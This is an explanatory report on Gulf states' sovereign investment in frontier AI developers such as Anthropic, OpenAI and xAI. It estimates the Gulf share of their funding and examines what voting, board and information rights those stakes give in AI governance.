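# Gulf states' investment in frontier AI and its influence on who takes part in AI governance

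## Who are the Gulf investors, and why does frontier AI need so much capital?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and most of the best-known ones are American. The work costs so much that these companies repeatedly raise money from outside investors. Some of the largest investors are funds and firms that Gulf governments control. The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain. No company in these states builds models that rival those of the leading American companies, but several of the states hold shares in those companies.

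Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. By the end of the day, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion on its stake, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). The price fell about 8.5 per cent the next day, so that figure applies only to the first day's close. The Qatar Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council had also backed Anthropic. MGX owns part of two of Anthropic's competitors as well, as Varghese notes in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026): OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since merged with his rocket company SpaceX.

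### What the money pays for

An AI model of this kind is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers feed it text, have it predict the next fragment of a word (a token), measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. The whole computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that the total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

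Most of the capital goes to compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. For example, one version of ALLaM, a Saudi Arabic language model, has 34 billion parameters and was reportedly trained on more than 500 billion Arabic tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 10²³ operations. If one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single chip would need about eight years to do this, and a thousand chips would need about three days. Training runs at the frontier are at least a hundred times larger, so the same thousand chips would need most of a year. A developer who wants the result in a month needs ten thousand or more chips working together.

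An AI chip is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, called GPUs. The Saudi company HUMAIN plans to acquire 600,000 of them, according to Ma's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer*. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, they would cost $18 billion.

The chips sit in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of power, because power limits how many chips they can hold. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reported in November that HUMAIN has a contract worth 8.8 billion riyals (about $2.3 billion) for a 250 MW data centre, or roughly $9.4 million per megawatt. That probably leaves out the chips, because HUMAIN intends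 to pay for GPUs through a separate fund. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) puts the cost of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi at around $30 billion, or about $6 million per megawatt, which can hardly include the chips either.

AI chips are made in factories called fabs. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to manufacture them, and a single advanced fab costs more than $10 billion upfront. In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was trying to finance an expansion of the world's chip-making capacity. He went to the UAE to meet officials and investors about the plan, which might have required trillions of dollars across the whole industry, as Mogielnicki recounts in *The Emergent Gulf Sovereign Wealth Fund-Global Tech Nexus*.

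Developers' own training costs are harder to determine. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and said, as Hancock reports, that it would use the money to expand its computing capacity. The money also has to cover salaries, failed experiments and the computing that serves paying customers, so the total is only an upper limit on how much of it could go to training, and far more than a single training run costs. It does show the scale of funding involved, and few investors can provide a meaningful share of that much money and then wait years for a return.

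A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, can often wait years for a return because it has no depositors to repay, and many such funds owe no pensions. Mogielnicki writes that ventures of this kind need deep pools of capital and long horizons.

### Abu Dhabi's three investors

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates, provides most of the country's AI money. The oldest of the emirate's three main AI investors is Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund with $385 billion in assets. Its stated purpose is to earn sustainable financial returns for the Government of Abu Dhabi and help diversify the UAE's economy (Zawya, *Strong performance by UAE portfolio drives Mubadala's growth in 2025*). Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, chairs the fund (WAM, the state news agency, *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Mubadala Board meeting*, 2026).

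G42, founded in 2018, is an operating company that builds data centres, runs cloud services and sells AI applications. Its controlling shareholder and chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a member of the ruling family. Mubadala also holds a stake, and Microsoft bought a minority share for $1.5 billion in 2024, so "state-owned" only partly describes the company.

MGX is the firm that buys stakes in AI developers. The Abu Dhabi government created it in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, to invest in AI and the industries that supply it. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX too. MGX also manages money for other investors. Its first fund closed at $49 billion, with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*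 (Dina, 2026) emphasizes these outside investors, but some of the money came from regional sovereign wealth funds, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX secures $50B for AI investments*, and is therefore state money, if not necessarily Abu Dhabi's. The money MGX invests may belong to Abu Dhabi, another government or a private institution.

Outside money also puts MGX under more pressure to return money quickly than a fund that answers to one government would face. At its October meeting, the board discussed selling some holdings to give MGX's investors early cash, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

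Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and he chairs both MGX and G42. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs second 2026 meeting of Board of Directors* (2026). MGX and G42 share other leaders too. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is vice-chairman of MGX and a director of G42, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on MGX's board. A foreign government may well find itself discussing both security and investment with Sheikh Tahnoon, whereas in most countries it would discuss them with different people.

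### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

Saudi Arabia does most of its AI investing through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. PIF's assets grew from $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion, according to annual report figures that FTI Consulting (2026) circulated. PIF has greater domestic responsibilities than Mubadala. It invested $199 billion in domestic priorities between 2021 and 2025, and estimates that it added more than $342 billion to the country's non-oil output over those years.

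The crown prince launched HUMAIN under PIF in May 2025 as the national AI company, covering data centres, cloud services, Arabic models and business applications. PIF also moved its earlier AI company, SCAI, into HUMAIN. Since 1 November 2026, PIF has owned 51 per cent of HUMAIN and the state oil company Aramco 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. HUMAIN aims for 3 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030. At the price per megawatt of its 250 MW contract, construction alone would cost about $28 billion, more than ten times the cash Aramco is putting in. EnterpriseAM reports that HUMAIN hopes to close the gap by signing customers first, then borrowing and raising outside equity against their contracts. HUMAIN also invests abroad, and its $3 billion stake in xAI has since turned into SpaceX shares.

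Qatar set up the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) in 2005 to invest the state's wealth overseas. The research firm Global SWF estimates QIA's assets at $580 billion, and about a third of that is companies in Qatar, now under a new domestic division, according to Arab News' *Qatar launches wealth fund division for domestic investments*. QIA's AI subsidiary, Qai, develops, operates and invests in AI systems. Abdulla Al-Misnad chairs Qai, according to Zawya's *Hamad Bin Khalifa University and Qai to advance AI research*. Qai has a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield.

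The Kuwait Investment Authority manages the state's oil savings and has been the most cautious of the group. In 2024, Mogielnicki wrote that it was a long way from taking an active role in technology because domestic politics constrained its decisions. It has since joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a consortium of BlackRock, Microsoft and others that hopes to invest up to $100 billion in data centres and related assets. This is still broadly consistent with his forecast, since the fund is a partner in a venture that others started.

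### Why these states invest

Officials most readily explain the investments as a way to secure income after oil. Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12 per cent of GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE is aiming for 40 per cent by 2031, according to Hancock. The UAE figure is so high that it is better read as an aspiration than a forecast. Talk of diversification also tends to blur the difference between investment gains and GDP, which counts production inside a country. A gain on Anthropic shares benefits the treasury but adds nothing to GDP. MGX plans to put up to 80 per cent of its portfolio into the United States, which makes sense for a fund seeking returns but does rather little for GDP at home. Data centres in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi add more to domestic output, though they employ few people once built.

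The returns are not guaranteed either. In 2017, PIF and Mubadala put large sums into SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which backed WeWork, an office-rental company that later filed for bankruptcy.

Energy and land are a second reason. Yasir al-Rumayyan, the head of PIF, told an investment meeting in Miami in February 2024 that the kingdom was "fairly well positioned" to become an AI hub outside the United States, citing its energy and political will. The Gulf's advantage is real, but it may come more from speed than from cheap power, since a Gulf government can provide a large site and power supply without years of permits and grid queues. A 1 GW data centre running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $440 million, less than a twentieth of the cost of the building at HUMAIN's contract price, and an even smaller share once chips are included.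 Even free electricity would therefore not transform the economics. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom Hancock quotes, also stresses speed, calling the Gulf's appetite for "scale and speed" an "external accelerator" for Washington.

The relationship with Washington is itself a motive for investing. After Microsoft bought into G42, the UAE's ambassador to the United States said that the two countries would be partners "at the leading edge of advanced computing technologies", and in 2025 the governments set up an AI Acceleration Partnership. The military conflict between the United States and Iran in 2026 made clear the value of American protection, and Gulf funds kept spending through it. They committed $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of the year, according to Global SWF figures in Zawya's *UAE's Mubadala tops wealth funds with $15.2bln invested in H1 2026*. However,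 that total covers every sector, and funds that simply liked the prices would probably have kept spending too. It is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that Gulf rulers invest in American AI partly for the sake of their security.

These states also want to own a technology that they would otherwise rent. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told government delegates that "every country needs to own the production of their own intelligence". Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, replied, "We completely subscribe to that vision." Huang had a commercial interest in giving this advice, since Nvidia sells the chips that such a policy requires, but the minister's agreement is good evidence of what the UAE wants. Ownership in Huang's sense would mean not depending on any other country's terms, which is in tension with the previous motive, because closer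 ties with Washington bring chips on American terms. Ma leaves open whether Abu Dhabi's build-up will stay aligned with the American technology system or help split the field into several systems.

### Three ways to influence a governance regime

A governance regime is the set of rules, institutions and checks that states use to jointly regulate an activity. The standard example is the control of nuclear material, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency is the institution, and its inspectors do the checking. Frontier AI has no regime this complete. Governments have only scattered summits, declarations and technical bodies, along with many proposals for something firmer.

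A state can influence a regime through a formal seat, meaning membership of a body that drafts the rules, votes on them or appoints the people who apply them. Seats are easy to count, but people can easily overrate their importance because a member can attend every meeting without changing anything.

A state can also matter because the rules would not work without it. Suppose the United States and China agreed to forbid training runs above a certain size. A developer trying to evade the ban would look for a country outside the agreement with enough chips in one place, and a Gulf state with several gigawatts of working data centres would be an obvious candidate. The signatories would then need that state to join, even if it had not been invited to the talks. This influence depends on capacity that is already running. It also shrinks if another government can cut off the chips, since that government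 could then enforce the ban in the Gulf state's place.

Finally, a state can influence someone who has a seat. A Gulf government might persuade the White House to favour looser rules on where companies may build, or a developer in which it holds shares might lobby American officials on its behalf. Of the three routes, this is the hardest to establish from outside, because a government that was persuaded looks the same as one that already held that view. It is also the only route that shares in Anthropic could open by themselves, since they give Abu Dhabi no vote in any international body and no treaty would fail if MGX stayed out of it.

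## How much of frontier AI do Gulf states fund?

Gulf states probably supply a few per cent of the money that the leading American developers raise. It is impossible to give an exact figure because developers usually publish the size of a funding round and the main investors, but not how much each one invested.

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors. Lead investors negotiate the price and usually buy large portions, and the others buy on the same terms. The "post-money" valuation reported in headlines is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares after the sale. An investor who pays $1 billion in a round with a $100 billion post-money valuation therefore owns 1 per cent of the company.

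The table lists the main rounds and share sales in which Gulf state investors, or firms they control, took part.

| Date | Developer | Size of the round or sale | Gulf investor and role | Amount the Gulf investor paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | $880 million (FTX's shares) | ATIC Third International, Abu Dhabi: largest buyer | $500 million |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | MGX: participant | Undisclosed |
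| 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | MGX: participant | Undisclosed |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | QIA: "significant investor" | Undisclosed |
| January–February 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | HUMAIN and MGX: participants | HUMAIN $3 billion; MGX undisclosed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX: co-lead; QIA: "significant investor" | Undisclosed |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX: co-lead | Undisclosed |
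| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | MGX: "significant investor" | Undisclosed |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion (first part of a larger round) | MGX: participant | Undisclosed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3 billion (stock market listing) | MGX: buyer | Undisclosed |

The deals add up to about $390 billion, and the two known Gulf payments add up to $3.5 billion. The actual Gulf total is between these figures, and details of a few deals suggest that it is much closer to the lower one.

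MGX, for example, co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March (OpenAI, 2026). Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reports that Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, so these three companies supplied 90 per cent of the round. A week before it closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that venture investors were putting in about $10 billion. MGX was one of five co-leads for that portion, and at least three more firms were joining. If the five co-leads had split it all equally, MGX would have paid $2 billion, or 1.6 per cent of the round. Even the entire $10 billion would have been only 8 per cent.

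The oldest deal in the table has the largest Gulf share, but it gave Anthropic no money to spend on chips or staff. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold two-thirds of its Anthropic shares, ATIC Third International, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government, bought 57 per cent of the shares sold, by value, according to figures from Data Center Dynamics. The proceeds went to FTX's estate.

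HUMAIN's purchase of xAI shares is the clearest case of a Gulf state funding a large part of an investment round. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) puts HUMAIN's contribution at $3 billion of the $20 billion raised, or 15 per cent. QIA has also backed xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). xAI's backers now hold shares in SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and rents out computing capacity. MGX owns shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic, which rents some of that capacity.

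Qatar's payments are harder to estimate. QIA (2025) announced that it joined Anthropic's September 2025 round, but bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that its stake was undisclosed. In February, Anthropic (2026) again named QIA among its significant investors. Anthropic (2026) did not list the fund among the investors in its May round, but that list covered only the larger ones.

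Varghese reports that the French developer Mistral, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the French state investment bank Bpifrance plan a venture called Campus AI to develop up to 3 GW of computing capacity, to which Mistral will have priority access. A count of funding rounds leaves this venture out because it would give Mistral computing capacity, not cash in return for shares.

Private Gulf investors also hold shares. The UAE property company Damac invested early in Anthropic, and its founder, Hussain Sajwani, claims to be making "[a] few billion dollars a month" from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX combined, according to The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026). Because that money is his company's, it does not belong in a total for Gulf states.

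### MGX's fund and its gain on Anthropic

MGX's $49 billion fund includes money from investors other than Abu Dhabi, and some of it may not have been paid in yet. Investors in a fund like this normally promise money at the start and pay it in when the manager finds something to buy. The manager chooses the investments, charges a fee and keeps part of any profit. MGX had aimed for $45 billion and had already invested in 14 companies through the fund before it closed, as Varghese reports. MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year over the next few years, according to NDTV. At that rate, the fund would last roughly five years.

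MGX has not published how much of the fund's money comes from investors outside the Gulf. If half does, a $1 billion purchase by the fund would include only $500 million from Gulf investors, although MGX would still decide how to invest the full $1 billion.

MGX also invests in many companies besides frontier developers. It joined a $5 billion round for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications from their own data, and two rounds for the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. MGX and its partners also bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it.

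MGX's reported gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic is unrealised, meaning it is the difference between what MGX paid for its shares and their current market value. How much MGX paid can't be calculated from the gain alone, but it can be estimated by comparison with Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, because more is known about GIC's purchases. GIC invested over $4.5 billion in three rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, according to Chong's *'IPO and beyond'*. At the first day's close of $97.17, it would have been worth $17.6 billion, a gain of about $2.90 for every dollar invested.

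If MGX did equally well, a $20 billion gain would mean it paid about $7 billion for shares worth $27 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* puts Anthropic's value at that close at $1.8 trillion, including shares owed to option holders, so MGX would own about 1.5 per cent of the company.

This estimate is rough. MGX owned some Anthropic shares before February 2026, and early shares gained more, so it may have paid less than $7 billion. It also bought shares in the listing, which gained only 17 per cent on the first day, so it may instead have paid more. Still, the result is plausible compared with GIC's stake, which The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) puts at about 1 per cent. Any shares that ATIC kept from the FTX sale would add to Abu Dhabi's holding, as would the Abu Dhabi Investment Council's shares.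 Both amounts are unknown.

Anthropic raised about $215 billion between September 2025 and its listing, including a private sale of shares to technology companies. MGX's estimated $7 billion is about 3 per cent of that. By comparison, Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google around 13 per cent, according to company filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

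### The scale of AI spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other capital goods, according to a Financial Times count cited in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). MGX's $10 billion a year is 1.4 per cent of that.

The comparison is slightly unfair to MGX because the four companies are buying buildings and equipment for all their businesses, while MGX mostly buys shares. Comparing MGX's spending with the money that developers raised may be fairer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised or secured commitments for about $355 billion in 2026, counting the rounds in the table and Anthropic's private share sale. If MGX had put all of its planned $10 billion for a year into these three, that money and HUMAIN's $3 billion would make up 3.7 per cent of the total.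 MGX's spending on data centres and drug companies lowers this share, while investments by QIA and other Abu Dhabi funds raise it by an unknown amount. UAE funds discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI in October. Even if they had invested all of that as well, the Gulf share would have been about 6.5 per cent.

Estimates that include data centres are larger. Emirati funds had put nearly $100 billion into AI start-ups and data centres over five years, and Saudi funds some $40 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *War will drain the Gulf's $6trn treasure chest*. The combined total is about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and it includes spending on sites in the Gulf.

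### Why a small share can still matter

Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company with such profits, so they have to cover their costs from customers, lenders and investors, and so far customers have not paid enough. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect Anthropic to generate more cash in a year than it spends until 2030, Mint reports.

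A developer also has to commit to computing capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. If it orders too little, customers go elsewhere, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. By June, Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute. One investor told Semafor that month that the company was doing "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. Selling shares suits this risk because the company never has to repay the money. At Anthropic's rate of spending, MGX's estimated $7 billion would pay for five or six months of computing, which could decide whether a company short of cash signs a contract for its next data centre.

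Gulf investors also don't make AI chips, whereas much of AI developers' other funding comes from suppliers, who often want something in return. Verdict reports that OpenAI agreed to use 2 GW of capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips as part of its deal with Amazon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic, but they also sell to it, buy from it and compete with it. A developer may prefer to take some money from a fund that has no cloud service to sell. Gulf funds offer this advantage, but so do GIC and large American asset managers.

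### Do developers need Gulf money?

Saying that an AI company "needs" Gulf investors can mean that its funding round would fail without them, or only that the round would be smaller or the shares cheaper. The evidence that rounds would fail is weak.

MGX co-led Anthropic's February round and QIA was a significant investor, but Anthropic named more than 35 other investors, including the leads, GIC and the American firm Coatue. Three months later it raised more than twice as much, with MGX in a lesser role. Investors in the November listing wanted about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to a Guardian report cited by Business Standard. Around half of the institutions that applied got none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). If MGX had stayed away, someone else would have bought its shares at or very near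 the same price.

OpenAI's March round also beat its target of $110 billion. Sam Altman had sought money for it in the Middle East around the start of the year and had met some of Abu Dhabi's main state funds, according to a Bloomberg report that Investor.bg's *OpenAI се обръща към Близкия изток в търсене на инвестиции* relays in Bulgarian. At that stage he wanted at least $50 billion. He ended up with far more, nearly all of it from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The Abu Dhabi funds may have offered less than he had hoped, or the technology companies may have offered more.

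In the autumn, OpenAI sought at least $30 billion, and UAE funds discussed supplying as much as $10 billion, or up to a third of the round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). OpenAI then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, Nairametrics reports. Its valuation was $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it had first sought, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A $10 billion contribution from the UAE funds would have made up at least half of the smaller round. MGX was among the investors, but the amount the UAE funds committed is undisclosed.

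Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in March, $35 billion depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (headline figures in Singapore dollars). OpenAI has put off its listing until at least 2027, so it may have to wait for that money. This makes its position in the autumn look weaker and makes investors who can pay now more valuable to it.

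Anthropic's change of mind about taking Gulf money is also evidence that the money was useful. The company had at first ruled it out on national-security and moral grounds, according to Semafor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change to staff in a 2025 memo. A company doesn't usually abandon a public principle for money it could easily get elsewhere. But later demand for Anthropic's shares suggests that refusing Gulf money would have been much easier by November 2026 than when Amodei wrote.

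Gulf money therefore seems to matter most when other investors are pulling back, because developers then have fewer alternatives and a fund that can invest several billion dollars has more bargaining power. When a developer can choose among dozens of funds, no single Gulf investor can demand much.

### What stock market listings change

A developer that lists its shares can raise money from anyone with a brokerage account. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public in its listing and another $26 billion in a private sale alongside it. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), the buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, none of which is a Gulf state fund.

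The Irish Times puts Anthropic's cash after the listing at about $230 billion, more than thirty times what MGX has probably invested in it. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future, partly because a public company can borrow more easily. It plans to spend about $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045. If it spent the same amount each year, that would be about $47 billion annually, and its cash would cover nearly five years of this spending without any revenue. Actual spending will probably vary more from year to year, but Anthropic no longer has to raise money from private investors every few months.

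Gulf funds can still finance a listed company by buying its bonds or paying for the data centres it rents. GIC did something similar in August 2026, when it formed a partnership with Anthropic and the investment manager Macquarie to build data centres. If Gulf funds do the same, their money may shift from developers' shares to infrastructure, where Anthropic's largest costs are.

xAI has access to public markets through SpaceX. OpenAI is the exception among the three, and the one with the most obvious reason to keep talking to Abu Dhabi. Its dependence may not last, because Anthropic's listing showed how much public investors will pay for a developer's shares. However, the fall in Anthropic's share price on its second day of trading would have cut the value of MGX's estimated stake by more than $2 billion. OpenAI can't count on the market being as generous in 2027.

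### War and Gulf budgets

Gulf funds would be of little help in a bad month if their own governments needed the money. Less than two weeks into the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, a Gulf official told Reuters that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their funds' investments, including whether to sell assets or go back on pledges. The UAE replied that it had not changed its plans, according to Zawya's *UAE says no change to investment plans*, and a Saudi source expected no change at PIF.

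Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing* reports that Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped much of the region's oil, and that the World Bank cut its forecast for Gulf growth in 2026 to 1.3 per cent, with Kuwait and Qatar expected to shrink by more than 5 per cent. Gulf governments used their wealth funds to fill budget gaps during the pandemic. Abu Dhabi took $24 billion out of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Kuwait took $25 billion out of its own fund, according to estimates in the Hindustan Times article. Each withdrawal was more than twice what MGX plans to invest in a year.

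So far, though, investment has gone up. The five biggest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion in March, April and May, a faster rate than over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf bosses optimistic over post-war rebound*. Some of those deals were probably under negotiation before the war, so the spring figures alone are weak evidence. But the pace continued. In October, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reported a Global SWF forecast that Gulf funds would invest $136 billion by the end of the year, their second-highest total on record. Nearly half of their investment had gone to the United States. The forecast assumes that the funds will invest much more in the second half of the year than in the first, and like the first-half total, it covers every sector.

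Pressure to spend at home varies from fund to fund. In *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026), Mogielnicki singles out PIF as a suitable source of money for domestic needs such as infrastructure and defence. PIF was already shifting towards domestic investment before the war, and its 2026–30 strategy includes a portfolio meant to drive local growth. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority has almost nothing invested at home and would have to change course sharply to meet such needs. Saudi money for American developers therefore looks more at risk than Abu Dhabi's. The war's final cost to these governments is unclear, since Mogielnicki still described it as ongoing in October, although Semafor had reported a signed peace deal months earlier.

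Gulf investors are less likely to withdraw from American AI deliberately, in protest against Washington's part in the war. Semafor, commenting on the first-quarter figures, points out that there are no rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic outside the United States in which they could put tens of billions of dollars, which weakens any threat to take the money elsewhere. MGX also has some protection from budget pressure, because part of its $49 billion comes from investors outside the region, whose commitments don't depend on oil prices or shipping through Hormuz.

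## What influence does a shareholding give over an AI developer?

A shareholder can influence a company by voting or by putting someone on its board. It may also receive information that outsiders don't, or threaten to withhold further investment. Managers may avoid offending an investor even if it has never asked them for anything.

Each kind of influence leaves different evidence. Charters and prospectuses show voting rights and board seats. Investment contracts set out rights to information, but companies rarely publish them, so evidence of these rights tends to come from lawsuits and leaks. A threat to withhold money might appear in correspondence, or in a company giving way just before a funding round. A company's unprompted caution is the hardest to detect. An outsider can only compare what the company did before and after it took the money, and what similar companies did without it.

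### Votes and board seats

Anthropic's listing forced it to describe its ownership in detail. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
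| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust has five trustees, and its rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders' single Class F share outvotes all other shareholders, so the outside investors together could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

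Even the largest investors in Anthropic, Amazon and Google, get no ordinary votes from their stakes of 14.7 and 13.7 per cent, which they hold in Class N stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

Neither MGX nor any other Gulf investor in Anthropic has published its percentage stake or announced a board seat. MGX's stake, roughly estimated earlier at $27 billion at the first day's close, would be about 280 million shares. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares make up 14.7 per cent of all Anthropic stock and 33.9 per cent of Class N, which implies about 7.4 billion Class A shares before Anthropic enlarged the offering. If MGX's shares are all Class A, it has nearly 4 per cent of the votes in that class and a little under 2 per cent of the total.

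The prospectus is consistent with a stake of this size. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, it names only Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, as significant shareholders and leaves out investors who hold less than 5 per cent and aren't selling. Better figures may come soon, because American rules require many large investment managers to list their US shares every quarter, and the lists for the end of December are due in mid-February 2027. A shareholder that passes 5 per cent of a voting class must also declare whether it intends to influence the company.

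The founders' share lapses if a supermajority of founders gives it up, or after fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days and a further 450-day transition has run out. Even then, The Business Times writes, shareholders would need 85 per cent of all Class A shares to take back the trust's board seats. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* come to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and some shares that Dario Amodei only votes on others' behalf. That is more than a fifth of the class, enough to block such a vote if the founders kept their shares. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but MGX cannot.

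OpenAI's structure is different, but the result for investors is much the same. Since its restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed all the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the company in that restructuring, slightly more than the foundation, but did not gain the power to choose the board. MGX's percentage is undisclosed, but the $2 billion it may have paid in March 2026 would have bought about 0.2 per cent.

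Elon Musk controls SpaceX, xAI's parent. Before SpaceX and xAI merged, SpaceX's filings with the Federal Communications Commission showed that he held nearly four-fifths of the votes and roughly half of the equity. The merger reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so HUMAIN's $3 billion investment became a stake of about a quarter of 1 per cent. HUMAIN, MGX and QIA have not announced a seat on its board.

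Investors can negotiate rights beyond voting power. In private funding rounds they usually buy preferred shares, which often come with a veto over a few specific decisions, such as issuing new shares that would be repaid before theirs. These vetoes protect the investor's money and normally end when the company goes public. MGX may have such rights at OpenAI, where it co-led a round, but the contracts are private.

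### What investors can learn

A large investor in a private developer may see its revenue forecasts, spending plans and the terms of its computing contracts. This information could help a government that wants to rent data centres to the developer, because it would show how much capacity the developer needs and when its existing contracts run out. It would not help anyone copy a model. The concern applies to the UAE because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which invests in AI developers, and G42, which builds data centres.

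Some evidence suggests that developers give certain investors this kind of access. Sam Altman testified in 2025 that OpenAI had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that this access would end if they made non-passive investments in competitors. MGX later co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round. It has not been disclosed whether MGX had such access to OpenAI's information or whether OpenAI regarded the Anthropic stake as passive.

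The Washington Post reported in 2022 that investors who put at least $250 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter would get special access to confidential company information. Qatar's fund put in $375 million. Twitter, renamed X, later merged with xAI.

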